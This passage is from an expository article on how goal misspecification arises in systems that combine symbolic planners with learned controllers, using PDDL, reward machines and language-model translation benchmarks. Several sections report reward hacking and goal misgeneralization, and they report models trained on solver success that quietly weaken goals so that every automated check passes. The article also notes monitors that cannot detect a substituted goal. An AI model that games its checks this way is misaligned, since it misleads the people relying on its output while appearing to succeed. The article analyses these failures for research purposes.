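# Where goal misspecification enters between symbolic planners and learned controllers

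## Planners, learned controllers and the interface between them

Many robots and software agents combine a symbolic planner with a learned controller. The planner works with named facts, such as "the glass is on the table", and searches for a sequence of actions that makes a stated goal true. The controller takes raw observations, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs motor commands. Engineers write the planner's facts and actions by hand or have a language model write them. They train the controller, which is usually a neural network whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

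The division goes back to early robot planning. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and distinguishes an operator from its associated routine. The operator is a description that the planner applies to a model of the world when searching for a plan. The routine is the code that moves the robot, and nothing in the notation ensures that it matches the operator.

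Before a motor turns, a person's wish becomes a formal goal, then a plan made up of modelled actions, then a series of skills trained with their own rewards. Sensors have to supply the facts at every stage. *Goal misspecification* means that the objective a component receives, correctly interpreted, differs from what the person wanted. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want. This is fairly easy for picking out photo tiles that contain a traffic light and much harder for most household chores.

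In an invented example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "clear the table". The robot's formal goal is that nothing is on the table. The person comes back to an empty table and a glass on the floor.

### Planning over named facts

In classical planning a state is a set of facts. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for turning text into planning problems, give the standard definition. Start with a finite set $P$ of propositions. A state $s \subseteq P$ contains exactly the propositions that are true in it. An action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, which must hold before the planner may apply it, a set $add(a)$ of facts that become true, and a set $del(a)$ of facts that become false. Applying it gives the state

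$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A goal is a set of facts $g \subseteq P$, and every state that contains $g$ is a goal state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, drew up for a planning competition. A domain file lists the predicates (named properties and relations) and the actions. A problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Part of the kitchen robot's files might look like this:

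```
(:action push-off
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :precondition (on-table ?x)
  :effect (and (on-floor ?x) (not (on-table ?x))))

(:init (on-table glass) (on-table plate) (hand-empty))
(:goal (forall (?x - item) (not (on-table ?x))))
```

(In the textbook definition, a goal can list only facts that must be true. PDDL also allows negation and "for all", which are both used to express "nothing on the table".) The domain's two remaining actions are `pick-up` and `put-in-sink`.

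In PDDL, the meaning of an omission depends on where it occurs. Any fact omitted from the initial state is false under the *closed-world assumption*, which applies unless the domain explicitly opts out. If the file does not list a fork on the table, the planner assumes there is none. Any predicate omitted from an action's effects stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention because the alternative, a separate axiom for everything that an action does not change, made search impractically slow. Any fact omitted from the goal can be either true or false in the final state, so the goal above is satisfied whether the glass is in the sink or on the floor.

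An example in the PDDL manual shows how omitting a single conjunct can misspecify a goal. Someone has a dictionary at home and a briefcase with a paycheck in it. They want the briefcase and the dictionary at work and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, so the goal has to include `(at P home)`, where `P` is the paycheck. Without that conjunct, the natural plan (put the dictionary in, carry the briefcase to work) satisfies the stated goal even though it takes the paycheck to work.

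PDDL tests the goal only in the final situation. The 1998 version had "safety constraints" for rules like never deleting a file without a backup, but a plan could break a constraint midway as long as it held again at the end.

In the kitchen example, pushing both items off takes two actions and carrying them to the sink takes four, so a planner that minimises steps will push. Others would push by accident. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a practical guide to the language, says that many planners optimise nothing and return whatever plan they can find fastest. The guide also stresses that predicates have no intrinsic meaning. For the planner, `on-floor` is defined by which actions switch it on and off and whether the initial state lists it. Renaming it `q17` would not change the plan. A human reader associates `on-floor` with broken glass and can easily forget that the planner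 has no such association.

### Policies, rewards and options

Learned controllers usually come with a different formalism, the Markov decision process. Here a state is the full situation of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, and an action is a small motor command. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted sum

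$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A planner needs units larger than single motor commands, such as "pick up the glass". *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard unit of this kind, the *option*. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where the initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start, the policy $\pi$ selects actions while it runs, and the stopping condition $\beta$ gives the probability that it terminates in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the initiation set includes only states where a door is present, the policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the stopping condition ends the option once the door is open.

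An option resembles a planner's action, and hybrid systems pair each skill with one action description. This pairing assumes that every physical state satisfying the preconditions lies in the option's initiation set $I$, that the policy works from those states, and that the predicted effects hold wherever the option stops. The definition of an option guarantees none of these conditions. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot-arm skill that stops either because the arm has reached its target or because something unexpected has pushed it outside the region where the skill applies. A planner that moves to its next step whenever a skill stops may therefore do so after the skill has failed. They also define running option *a* and then option *b* so that *b* does not run if *a* ends outside *b*'s initiation set.

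### Reward machines and the labelling function

A designer can turn the symbolic goal into a reward and train a controller on it, instead of handing a plan to ready-made skills. This is difficult because many goals depend on history. For example, a robot in a grid of rooms might have to fetch coffee and then take it to the office. It should be rewarded for being in the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, and its current position does not show whether it has.

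Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, solve this with a finite-state automaton. A reward machine has a finite set $U$ of states, an initial state $u_0$, some terminal states, a function $\delta_u$ that gives the next state from the current one and the propositions true at that moment, and a function $\delta_r$ that sets the reward. (In the simple version $\delta_r$ returns a number. In the general version it returns a whole reward function for that stage of the task.) The propositions come from a *labelling function*

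$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{P},$$

which takes a physical state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the set of propositions that hold.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a robot must visit a coffee machine and then an office. One version adds decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. Its automaton starts in $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the label contains "coffee". From $u_1$, a label with "office" and without "decoration" ends the episode with a reward of 1. In either state, a label with "decoration" ends the episode with no reward. The paper also traces a successful run of the version without decorations. The robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down twice to the office. The labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {},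 {office}, and the robot receives the reward of 1 at the last one. Because the automaton's state records how far the task has got, ordinary reinforcement learning works again once the policy can see the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ instead of $s$ alone.

This is more expressive than a classical goal. "Never step on a decoration" is a condition on the whole run, which PDDL's final-state test cannot express. A finite automaton still has limits and cannot, for instance, count visits to a place without bound. The designer can also omit a condition, just as with a classical goal. If the designer leaves "and no decoration" out of the automaton and the quickest route to the office crosses a vase, discounting makes that route the best one. All of this also depends on $L$, which is an exact lookup in a gridworld but a sensor or a classifier on a real robot. Parac and colleagues take noisy labels as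 the normal case.

### Why planners trust the level below

Splitting a task into levels reduces the search needed to find a plan. Roughly, Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* models finding a plan of $\ell$ steps, with $b$ choices at each step, as taking on the order of $b^{\ell}$ operations. With nine steps and five choices, that is $5^9$, or nearly two million. If the planner instead finds a three-step abstract plan and then fills each of its three gaps with three concrete steps, it runs four searches of $5^3 = 125$ operations each, for a total of 500.

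The saving depends on the abstract plan being usable. Bacchus and Yang (1991) formalized this in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without going back to change the abstract plan. They later called it a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". When a hierarchy lacks the property, the planner may have to discard abstract plans and try others. In their experiments, planning with a hierarchy that produced many unusable abstract plans was sometimes slower than planning without one.

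Robotics adopted a stronger form of the assumption. As Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) point out in *ViPlan*, a planner can ignore everything that happens between one symbolic state and the next because it treats low-level controllers as if they achieved each action's effects perfectly. Bacchus and Yang's property requires only that some concrete solution exist beneath the abstract one, but a robot needs the particular policy it has trained to produce that solution. When a refinement fails, a planner working alone wastes computing time and can back up and try again. A robot encounters the failure during execution, when it may already be holding an object. Merler and colleagues give the example of an arm that knocks over one bowl while moving another. The action may have achieved its listed effect, but it has also changed other facts, so the planner's state is wrong until the system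 observes the scene again.

### A working definition of misspecification

A trajectory is the full physical history of one run. Let $W$ be the set of trajectories that the person would accept and $G$ the set of trajectories whose labels satisfy the formal goal. The goal is misspecified to the extent that $G$ and $W$ differ.

$G$ and $W$ can differ in either direction. The run that leaves a glass on the floor belongs to $G$ but not to $W$. Suppose there is also a vase of flowers on the table, and the person would be happy to find it still there. Runs that leave the vase in place belong to $W$ but not to $G$, so the robot removes it. Mistakes of this second kind get less attention, probably because they look like fussiness or needless refusal more often than like accidents.

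The difference can come from the formula, from the vocabulary or from the labels, and these call for different repairs.

- The formula is at fault if the predicates are adequate and the detectors correct, and a different formula over the same predicates would have matched $W$. The kitchen goal is like this, because `on-floor` exists and the goal fails to mention it. (Language models make such errors when they write the goal: in Zuo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's PDDL problems were solvable 94.4% of the time and correct 24.8% of the time.)
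- The vocabulary is at fault if two runs get identical labels even from perfect detectors, and the person would accept only one of them. Suppose the domain had no `on-floor` or `broken`. Then no formula could separate a glass on the shelf from a glass in pieces. Parac and colleagues state the matching requirement for reward machines: the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward.
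- The labels are at fault if the formula would be right given true facts, and the detector reports false ones.

A yes-or-no goal is a special case of a preference ordering. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference ordering that the true objective induces. This definition covers degrees of better and worse, which $W$ does not. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts wrong rewards into misweighting (the right considerations in the wrong proportions), wrong ontology (a different quantity standing in for the same concept) and wrong scope (measuring only part of the domain, as when a city monitors traffic only on highways and pushes the jams into side streets). Wrong ontology and wrong scope are close to vocabulary errors. Misweighting has no counterpart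 in a yes-or-no goal, but it can occur once actions have costs.

Under a strict reading of the definition, almost every practical goal is misspecified, since nobody writes down everything they would object to. The misspecification matters in practice when the planner or the training process ends up in the part of $G$ outside $W$.

Even a perfect goal does not settle what the robot does, because the controller can add a difference of its own. The planner may have wrong descriptions of the skills, so that it predicts a run inside $G$ and gets one outside it. Or the reward that trained a skill may itself be a misspecified goal, one level down. In the kitchen, each layer can break the glass while all the others work:

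| Layer | How the glass reaches the floor |
| --- | --- |
| Formal goal | The goal asks only for an empty table, and pushing takes fewer steps than carrying. |
| Domain model | The goal forbids items on the floor, but the description of `push-off` omits the fall, so the planner predicts a clear floor. |
| Symbol grounding | The detector for "in the sink" returns true while the glass is balanced on the rim, and the hand opens. |
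| Skill preconditions and effects | The description of `pick-up` covers any item on the table, and the trained grasp slips on wet glass. |
| Subgoal reward | Training paid `pick-up` as soon as the glass lost contact with the table, so the policy flicks it. |
| Execution | The plan calls for the sink, and the controller repeats a habit from training and lets go over a drying rack that this kitchen lacks. |

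### Telling a wrong goal from a failure to reach it

A dropped glass looks the same whichever failure in the table caused it. In a *capability failure*, the objective was right but the system failed to achieve it, and the remedy is more training, better hardware or a faster search. Those remedies can do harm when the goal is misspecified, which suggests testing for misspecification by asking whether a better optimiser would make the outcome worse.

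Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence that the test detects something real. They built nine misspecified rewards across four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on the wrong reward and scored them on the right one. They mainly varied network size, by two to four orders of magnitude. In one traffic task, the true aim included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left that car's passengers stuck. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, as a qualitatively new behaviour appeared at some threshold of network size.

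In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, because passing checkpoints also earns points. A proxy can therefore be misspecified even if the true reward does not fall as networks get larger. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a misspecified proxy as one that correlates with the true objective over some range of policies without being robustly aligned with it. An optimiser that stays within that range does no damage.

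A "yes" may also come from a wrong goal that the policy learned and nobody wrote. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes agents that stop acting usefully in unfamiliar conditions from agents that keep their skills but pursue something other than the training reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts one of its experiments, in which a policy kept competently collecting keys at test time, though most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise, the failure is one of capability. In cases like the keys, a more competent policy can do worse even when the written reward is correct. The test therefore detects a wrong goal, whether written or learned, and determining which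 requires examining the specification itself.

In a hybrid system, "a better optimiser" is also ambiguous until one says which component improves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes this point about an agent that plans with separate models of reward and of how the world changes. A more accurate world model helps if the reward model is sound, but if the reward model is biased, it makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal. The quality of a goal and the ability to pursue it are not fully independent, either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that propose their own targets, maps this distinction onto the validity of a target and the competence to reach it, and observes that judging whether a target is feasible already draws on knowledge of what the agent can do.

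The practical rule is to keep one component's objective fixed, improve only how well the component achieves it, and ask what the person would find in the kitchen. A faster search for the shortest plan finds `push-off` sooner. More training on the lost-contact reward makes the flick quicker and more reliable. Training the grasp on wet glasses, however, gets the glass into the sink.

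## Translating an instruction into a formal goal

Most people who instruct robots cannot write PDDL, so many systems have a language model write it. The approach goes back to *LLM+P* (2023). A language model converts a description of the task into a PDDL file, a classical planner searches for a plan, and the language model translates the plan into ordinary sentences. This combination found optimal plans for most of the robot planning problems it was tested on. Language models that planned on their own usually failed to produce even a workable plan.

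It makes sense to have a language model write the problem file and a planner solve it, because language models handle loose wording well but long searches badly, while planners handle long searches well but can't interpret loose wording. But the plan is only guaranteed to be correct for the problem the language model wrote down, which may not match the original instruction.

### What a planner can reject

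Suppose the person says "put the glass in the sink". The generated file can turn out in four ways:

| Outcome | Example | What the planner returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unparseable | The goal lacks a closing bracket. | A syntax error |
| Unsolvable | The initial state omits `(hand-empty)`, so `pick-up` never applies. | No plan |
| Solvable but wrong | The goal is `(not (on-table glass))`. | A plan that pushes the glass off the table |
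| Correct | The goal is `(in-sink glass)`. | A plan that carries the glass to the sink |

The planner rejects the first two files and returns a plan for the other two. It cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a correct one because neither of its inputs, the domain file and the problem file, contains the instruction. Adding a plan validator does not solve this. VAL, the usual one, checks that each action in the plan is applicable and that the final state satisfies the goal, but it reads the goal from the same generated file. Together, the planner and validator establish that the predicted run belongs to $G$, the set of runs that satisfy the formal goal. A mistranslation is a difference between $G$ and $W$, the set of runs the person would accept.

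A correct translation can also be unsolvable. No action in this kitchen moves an item from the sink back to the table, so if the plate is in the sink and the person wants it on the table, the correct goal `(on-table plate)` has no plan. The planner should then report that no plan exists, because any edit to the file that yields a plan would change the request or the facts.

### Measuring the gap between solvable and correct

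Counting the solvable-but-wrong files requires a test of whether a generated problem means the same as a reference problem. For their benchmark, Planetarium, Zuo and colleagues define two problems as equivalent if a one-to-one renaming of propositions turns one into the other, so that the states, actions, initial state and set of goal states all coincide. Both problems share a domain file, so in practice the renaming only has to match up the objects. Comparing the text would miss equivalent files that name their objects differently, list facts in a different order, or spell out more or less of the goal.

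Sets of goal states are hard to compare because a goal can leave facts unstated. Planetarium therefore completes each goal before comparing it, by adding every fact that is true in all the goal states reachable from the initial state. For example, in a world with two blocks, *a* and *b*, and an arm that holds one block at a time, the goal `(on a b)` does not state that *b* is on the table, that nothing is on *a*, or that the arm is empty. These three facts follow from the goal, so a file that lists all four facts means the same as one that lists only `(on a b)`. If there is a third block, *c*, then *b* could be on *c*, so a goal that also requires *b* to be on the table is stricter than `(on a b)` alone.

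After this step, the algorithm turns each problem into a graph. Each object and fact gets a node, and edges run from each fact to the objects it concerns. Edge labels record the predicate, the argument's position, and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. Two problems are equivalent exactly when some matching of nodes makes their graphs identical. For a request like "make a tower of height 3", which doesn't specify the blocks, the algorithm compares the initial and goal graphs separately and so accepts any choice of blocks. Zuo and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct. However, the completion step needs its own efficient code for each domain, and they wrote it for only three: Blocks World, Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles.

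In a 2024 test, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files were parseable, 94.4% were solvable (a plan existed), and 24.8% were correct. Only solvable files could count as correct, so about three quarters of the solvable files were wrong. Fine-tuning helped somewhat, and the best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, got 34.2% correct.

Some of these errors were harmless. The Blocks World and Gripper domains had no object types, but the models kept adding them, probably because many published versions of these domains have them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. The comparison also covers the initial state, and a file with a wrong initial fact can still contain the goal the person wanted. The share of files with a wrong goal must therefore have been smaller than three quarters, though it is hard to say by how much.

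Newer models have nearly closed the gap on this benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. All of Opus 4.7's final files were equivalent to the reference. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 93%, or 98% with a worked example in the prompt. (The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still cites 24.8% to 34.2%, which describes the models of 2024.)

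Automatic checks miss the kind of error that remains. When given no worked example, GPT-5.5 completed 59 files, and all of them passed every check in the pipeline: a parser, a test of conformity with the domain, a planner, VAL, and a second call to a language model that compared the file with the description. Four of the 59 were still not equivalent to the reference.

Results are much less clear for PDDL 2.1, an extension with numbers, durations and a *metric*, a quantity for the planner to minimise or maximise. On 60 such problems, 93% to 100% of the two models' final files passed all the checks, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. This match is stricter than Planetarium's because it has no goal completion and every object, fact and metric must agree up to renaming. Rosa and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not prove an error.

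One of their examples, from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, is clearly an error. The description asks a rover to collect a soil sample, transmit the data and minimise the number of recharges. The generated file has the right goal but no metric, so a plan with ten recharges counts as equal to a plan with none.

All of these scores depend on a reference. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that current evaluations compare specifications with a ground truth, which new domains lack. The benchmarks also treat the reference as what the person wanted. If a benchmark's designer had written "nothing is on the table" for "clear the table", a model that wrote the same formula would get a perfect score even though the glass would still end up on the floor.

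### Requests that the vocabulary cannot express

Planetarium's descriptions come from templates, and each has a correct translation, but people's requests often have none because the domain lacks the necessary predicates. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested such requests in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, which uses planning to test video games, wrote 90 goals for eight domains. More than half of the goals came from people who had no experience of PDDL modelling and had not seen the domain files. The given domain could not express 45 of the goals, and for these the correct answer was a short explanation of why not.

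In the first-person shooter domain, for example, the predicates and numbers cover weapons, ammunition and health. "Eliminate bot b1" can be translated into a formal goal, but "eliminate a bot with a shotgun", "hide under a staircase" and "jump ten times" cannot.

Six 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each wrote a goal in two to four of the 45 cases (4% to 9%) where no goal could express the request. Each also declined between zero and three requests that the domain could express. A few expressible requests apparently got a wrong formula, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94% implies about five errors, of which three were goals for inexpressible requests and none were refusals or syntax errors.

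In two invented substitutions, the nearest goal in the vocabulary replaces the instruction. "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" becomes "some bot is dead", and "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes", which is also on the inexpressible list, becomes "the player has 10,000 resources". The planner might achieve the first goal by shooting the bot with a pistol. The game test would then pass, and the tester would conclude that the shotgun works although nobody had fired it.

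This translation error probably matters most for alignment, because it is goal misspecification in the strict sense and is unusually hard to notice later. A second model or a person who reads the file can find the right formula if the vocabulary can express it, but if the vocabulary lacks a predicate for the difference, no component that relies on the same predicates can detect the error. That includes any monitor that checks whether the goal was reached. The system could instead have safely reported that it could not represent the request.

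Whether a model takes that alternative depends partly on the prompt. With an earlier version of their prompt, Balyo and colleagues often got goals for inexpressible requests. They then listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and told the models how to decline, so the two to four cases per model are what remained after this correction. Many pipelines have no such exit. The generation prompt that Rosa and colleagues used, for instance, asks for PDDL text only, without explanations, and for a problem that a planner can solve. This does no harm on a benchmark where every description has a translation, but it would be a bad prompt for the shotgun request. (The same substitution can occur when a language model writes a reward machine.)

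Even the line between expressible and inexpressible instructions is debatable. Balyo and colleagues count "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, but their prompt asks only for the goal clause, which has no place for "as fast as possible". A translation could therefore count as correct and still omit the requirement for speed.

The 24.8% and 92–96% scores come from different tasks, so the gap between them does not measure progress on a single task. In Planetarium the model has to write the objects, the initial state and the goal, and one wrong fact anywhere makes the file wrong. In the game-testing study the model gets the list of objects and writes only the goal, since the initial state comes from the game. An expert reviewed every translation that did not match a stored answer, which is more forgiving than Planetarium's test of graph equivalence. The correct response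 to half of the study's items is a refusal, so a model that always refused would score 50%. The models are also about a year apart. Rosa and colleagues' reruns on Planetarium are better evidence of progress, and they contain no inexpressible requests.

### Training on the planner's verdict

Checking a file with a planner takes very little compute and needs no human labels, so the result is an attractive training signal. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, combine this signal with reference files. Their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, has about 460,000 pairs of descriptions and solvable problems in 13 domains. They fine-tune a model on reference files and also train it to prefer a reference file over corrupted copies. When the trained model writes a file that fails, a repair loop returns the error messages from the validator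 and the planner, and the model edits the file up to five times.

The evaluation measures the share of files that parse, the share of parseable files that are solvable, and the overlap with the reference file (the number of facts in both files divided by the number in either). For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning raised solvability from 9.7% to 80.1% and overlap from 52.9% to 82.5%. The repair loop then raised them to 80.7% and 82.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on the reference files, which carry the meaning of the descriptions, and very little came from the loop. For Qwen3-8B, the loop raised solvability from 77.2% to 78.9%, while overlap fell from 81.2% to 80.8%.

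A fourth metric, plan consistency, measures whether the generated and reference problems lead to similar plans of similar cost. Llama's final score of 81.2% is hard to interpret. All the reference problems are solvable, so by the paper's definition the score cannot exceed the share of files that both parse and have a plan, which is about 69% (0.849 × 0.807). The reported figure probably uses a different denominator.

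Two features of this design leave room for wrong goals. First, the corrupted copies in the preference training are all either unsolvable or have a much worse plan than the reference, so the model never learns to avoid a copy with an easier goal and a shorter plan. Second, the repair loop stops as soon as the file is solvable. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a delivery problem lacks a connection between two locations, so the truck cannot move. The planner's message points to the gap, and the model adds the connection. This edit restores the meaning if the description mentions that road. But the same message could prompt the same edit when there is no such road, and the plan would then send a truck down it anyway. The benchmark cannot detect this error because it contains only solvable problems.

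In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) study a model rewarded only for solver success. The model writes both the domain file and the problem file, and they check separately whether solvable results are faithful to the original task. They call the unfaithful share of solvable results *drift*.

| Method | Solvable | Solvable and faithful | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
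| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as in LLM+P | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Training on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Training with three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on solver success produced more solvable files but slightly fewer faithful ones. The drop in faithful files may be noise, since the first two rows come from different comparisons, but the rise in drift is large. The most common kind of drift was a weakened goal, which accounted for 38% of the unfaithful files. This is expected when training rewards solvability, because removing a condition from a goal never makes the goal harder to reach.

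The third row is the paper's own method, in which one model serves as an Actor that writes the files, a Judge that scores them and an Editor that repairs them. The Judge learns only to predict the solver's verdict, and nothing in the training rewards faithfulness. Yet among solvable files, it scored a faithful file higher than an unfaithful one about 89% of the time, which is impressive and a bit puzzling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score picks up structural quality beyond solvability. Their formal guarantee for the Judge assumes that solver success and correctness rarely disagree, but in their own experiment with solver-only training, the two disagree in at least 14% of cases. The tables also seem to conflict about the version without a Judge. On a variant of Blocks World with disguised names, it solves nothing in one table and is faithful on 13% of problems in another. The evidence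 that solver-only training causes drift is more convincing than the explanation of how the method prevents it.

### What repair does to semantic errors

Repair loops use the same signal without changing the model's weights. The clearest measurement of their effect comes from *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026). Unlike LLM+P, which needs a ready-made domain file and worked examples, the PDDLCoder agent writes both the domain and problem files from a plain description and a list of the available actions with their parameters. It can edit the files, run a syntax check, call a planner and have a language model critique the plan. This critic receives the description and the plan but not the generated PDDL, so it evaluates only whether the plan would accomplish the task.

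The accompanying benchmark, NL-pddlgym, has 711 problems in 23 domains. It runs the plan in a simulator that has the true rules and the true goal, rather than comparing files, and sorts the result into four levels: invalid PDDL (0), valid PDDL without a plan (1), a plan that fails in the simulator (2), and a plan that solves the task (3). On 106 problems from four domains reserved for testing, PDDLCoder with DeepSeek v4 Flash reached level 3 in 89.6% of cases. The same model solved 74.5% when it wrote plans directly after reasoning step by step.

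Laule and colleagues also removed tools one at a time, which separates the effect of solvability feedback from the effect of the critic:

| Tools | Invalid file or no plan | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan solves the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing only | 19 | 19 | 68 |
| Editing, syntax check and planner | 5 | 28 | 73 |
| All tools, including the critic | 2 | 9 | 95 |

Feedback from the syntax check and the planner removed 14 of the 19 visible failures. On balance, five of these became correct plans and nine became wrong ones. Among the runs that returned a plan, the share with a wrong plan rose from 22% to 28%. With the critic, it fell to 9%. A user who saw only whether the system returned a plan would have thought the second version much better than the first.

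These are single runs, so the exact counts could shift. A separate language model translates each plan into the simulator's actions, and it fails about 2% of the time even on correct plans. Many of the wrong plans come from a faulty domain file, not a faulty goal. In one domain, a robot sorts rings on pegs, and the generated rules often let it pull a ring out from under another. The agent solved 40% of these problems without the critic and 93% with it. On the Tower of Hanoi problems, the critic seems to have lowered the success rate, which was 85% without it and 75% with it.

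Rosa and colleagues' loop includes a critic from the start, and their results show that this is no guarantee. The table gives the net change that repair made to the number of files that passed all checks and to the number that matched the reference:

| Model and problems | Change in files that pass | Change in files that match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7, Planetarium | +2 | +2 |
| GPT-5.5, Planetarium | +2 | 0 |
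| GPT-4.1-mini, Planetarium | +10 | +5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three domains without an equivalence test | +1 | −6 |

(These are the runs without a worked example. The last row uses the strict match, so some of the six lost files may still mean the right thing.)

A mistaken critic can make a correct file worse, because its complaint becomes an instruction to change something. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files the critic accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful. In one case, it objected that a crate could not be both "clear" and on top of another crate, though in that domain "clear" only means that nothing is on top of it. Stronger models are probably better critics, but the paper includes no such check for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

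Repair driven by solvability alone does not tend to correct a wrong goal. It never starts if the file is solvable but wrong. If the file is unsolvable, it accepts any edit that yields a plan, and weakening the goal is often the easiest one. Correcting the meaning requires a language model or a person to check the file against the instruction, and the benefit depends on how good that check is.

Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, avoid much of the repair by checking the specification as the model builds it. Instead of writing a PDDL file, the model declares objects, initial facts and goals through calls to a planning library, which rejects any declaration that does not fit the domain. Compared with writing PDDL directly, this reduced the share of wrong problem files from 7.06% to 0.24% for Qwen 3.5 and from 5.53% to 0.59%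 for GPT-OSS, on 2,550 problems with templated descriptions. Of the six problems Qwen still got wrong, two led to invalid plans. The other four produced plans that happened to solve the true problem, so a test that only executes plans would have missed those errors.

The library checks form, such as whether an object exists and whether a predicate has the right number of arguments. This also catches many errors in meaning, since a confused declaration is often malformed too. Saraiva and Kirste estimate that 43% of the rejected calls would have made the problem inaccurate. But `(not (on-table glass))` is well formed, so the library would accept it as a translation of "put the glass in the sink".

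## What the domain model leaves out

A person asks the kitchen robot to put the glass and the plate in the sink. The request is correctly translated into the goal `(and (in-sink glass) (in-sink plate))`. The robot puts the glass in first, then sets the heavy plate on top of it, and the glass cracks. The planner had two plans of four actions each, glass first or plate first. It had no basis for ranking the plans because the domain file has no `broken` predicate.

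The repair requires adding the predicate `broken` and including it in the effects of `put-in-sink`. Without that effect, the person can add `(not (broken glass))` to the goal and the planner may still put the glass in first, because it predicts that the glass will stay intact in either order.

### Why no action description is complete

The *frame problem* is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The STRIPS and PDDL convention solves this by treating any fact that an action's description doesn't mention as unchanged, but omitting an effect then implies that it never happens. If the description of `put-in-sink` doesn't mention `broken`, for example, it implies that putting an object in the sink never breaks it.

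The *qualification problem* is that an action's preconditions can never all be listed. `pick-up` needs an empty hand, but it also needs a glass that is not glued to the table, a grip that is not greasy, and an arm that is free to move. The *ramification problem* is the same difficulty with indirect effects. If the plate cracks the glass, the crack leaves splinters, and the next person to reach into the sink cuts a finger. A modeller has to end each list somewhere, and usually includes only what the task requires.

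### When the goal and the model have different authors

For much of the history of planning, the same person wrote the domain and the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that the two therefore matched, because the model contained the facts relevant to the task and the goal covered the ones that mattered. This no longer holds when the model is learned from data, since the person who sets the goal may never have seen the list of predicates and has not had to think through the physical situation as a modeller would.

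They define a side effect as any real-world change that the plan causes but the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This includes harmless and welcome changes, and changes that the model cannot represent. They then describe six situations in which people leave something out of a goal. In the kitchen, these might look as follows.

1. **The person does not think of the side effect.** The model has `broken` and predicts it correctly, but it never occurs to the person that a plate could crack a glass. Building the model by hand might have forced the thought.
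2. **The person misunderstands a predicate.** The model has `fragile`, and the person adds a condition that nothing fragile may lie under another item. In the learned model, `fragile` turns out to be true of thin crystal and false of ordinary tumblers.
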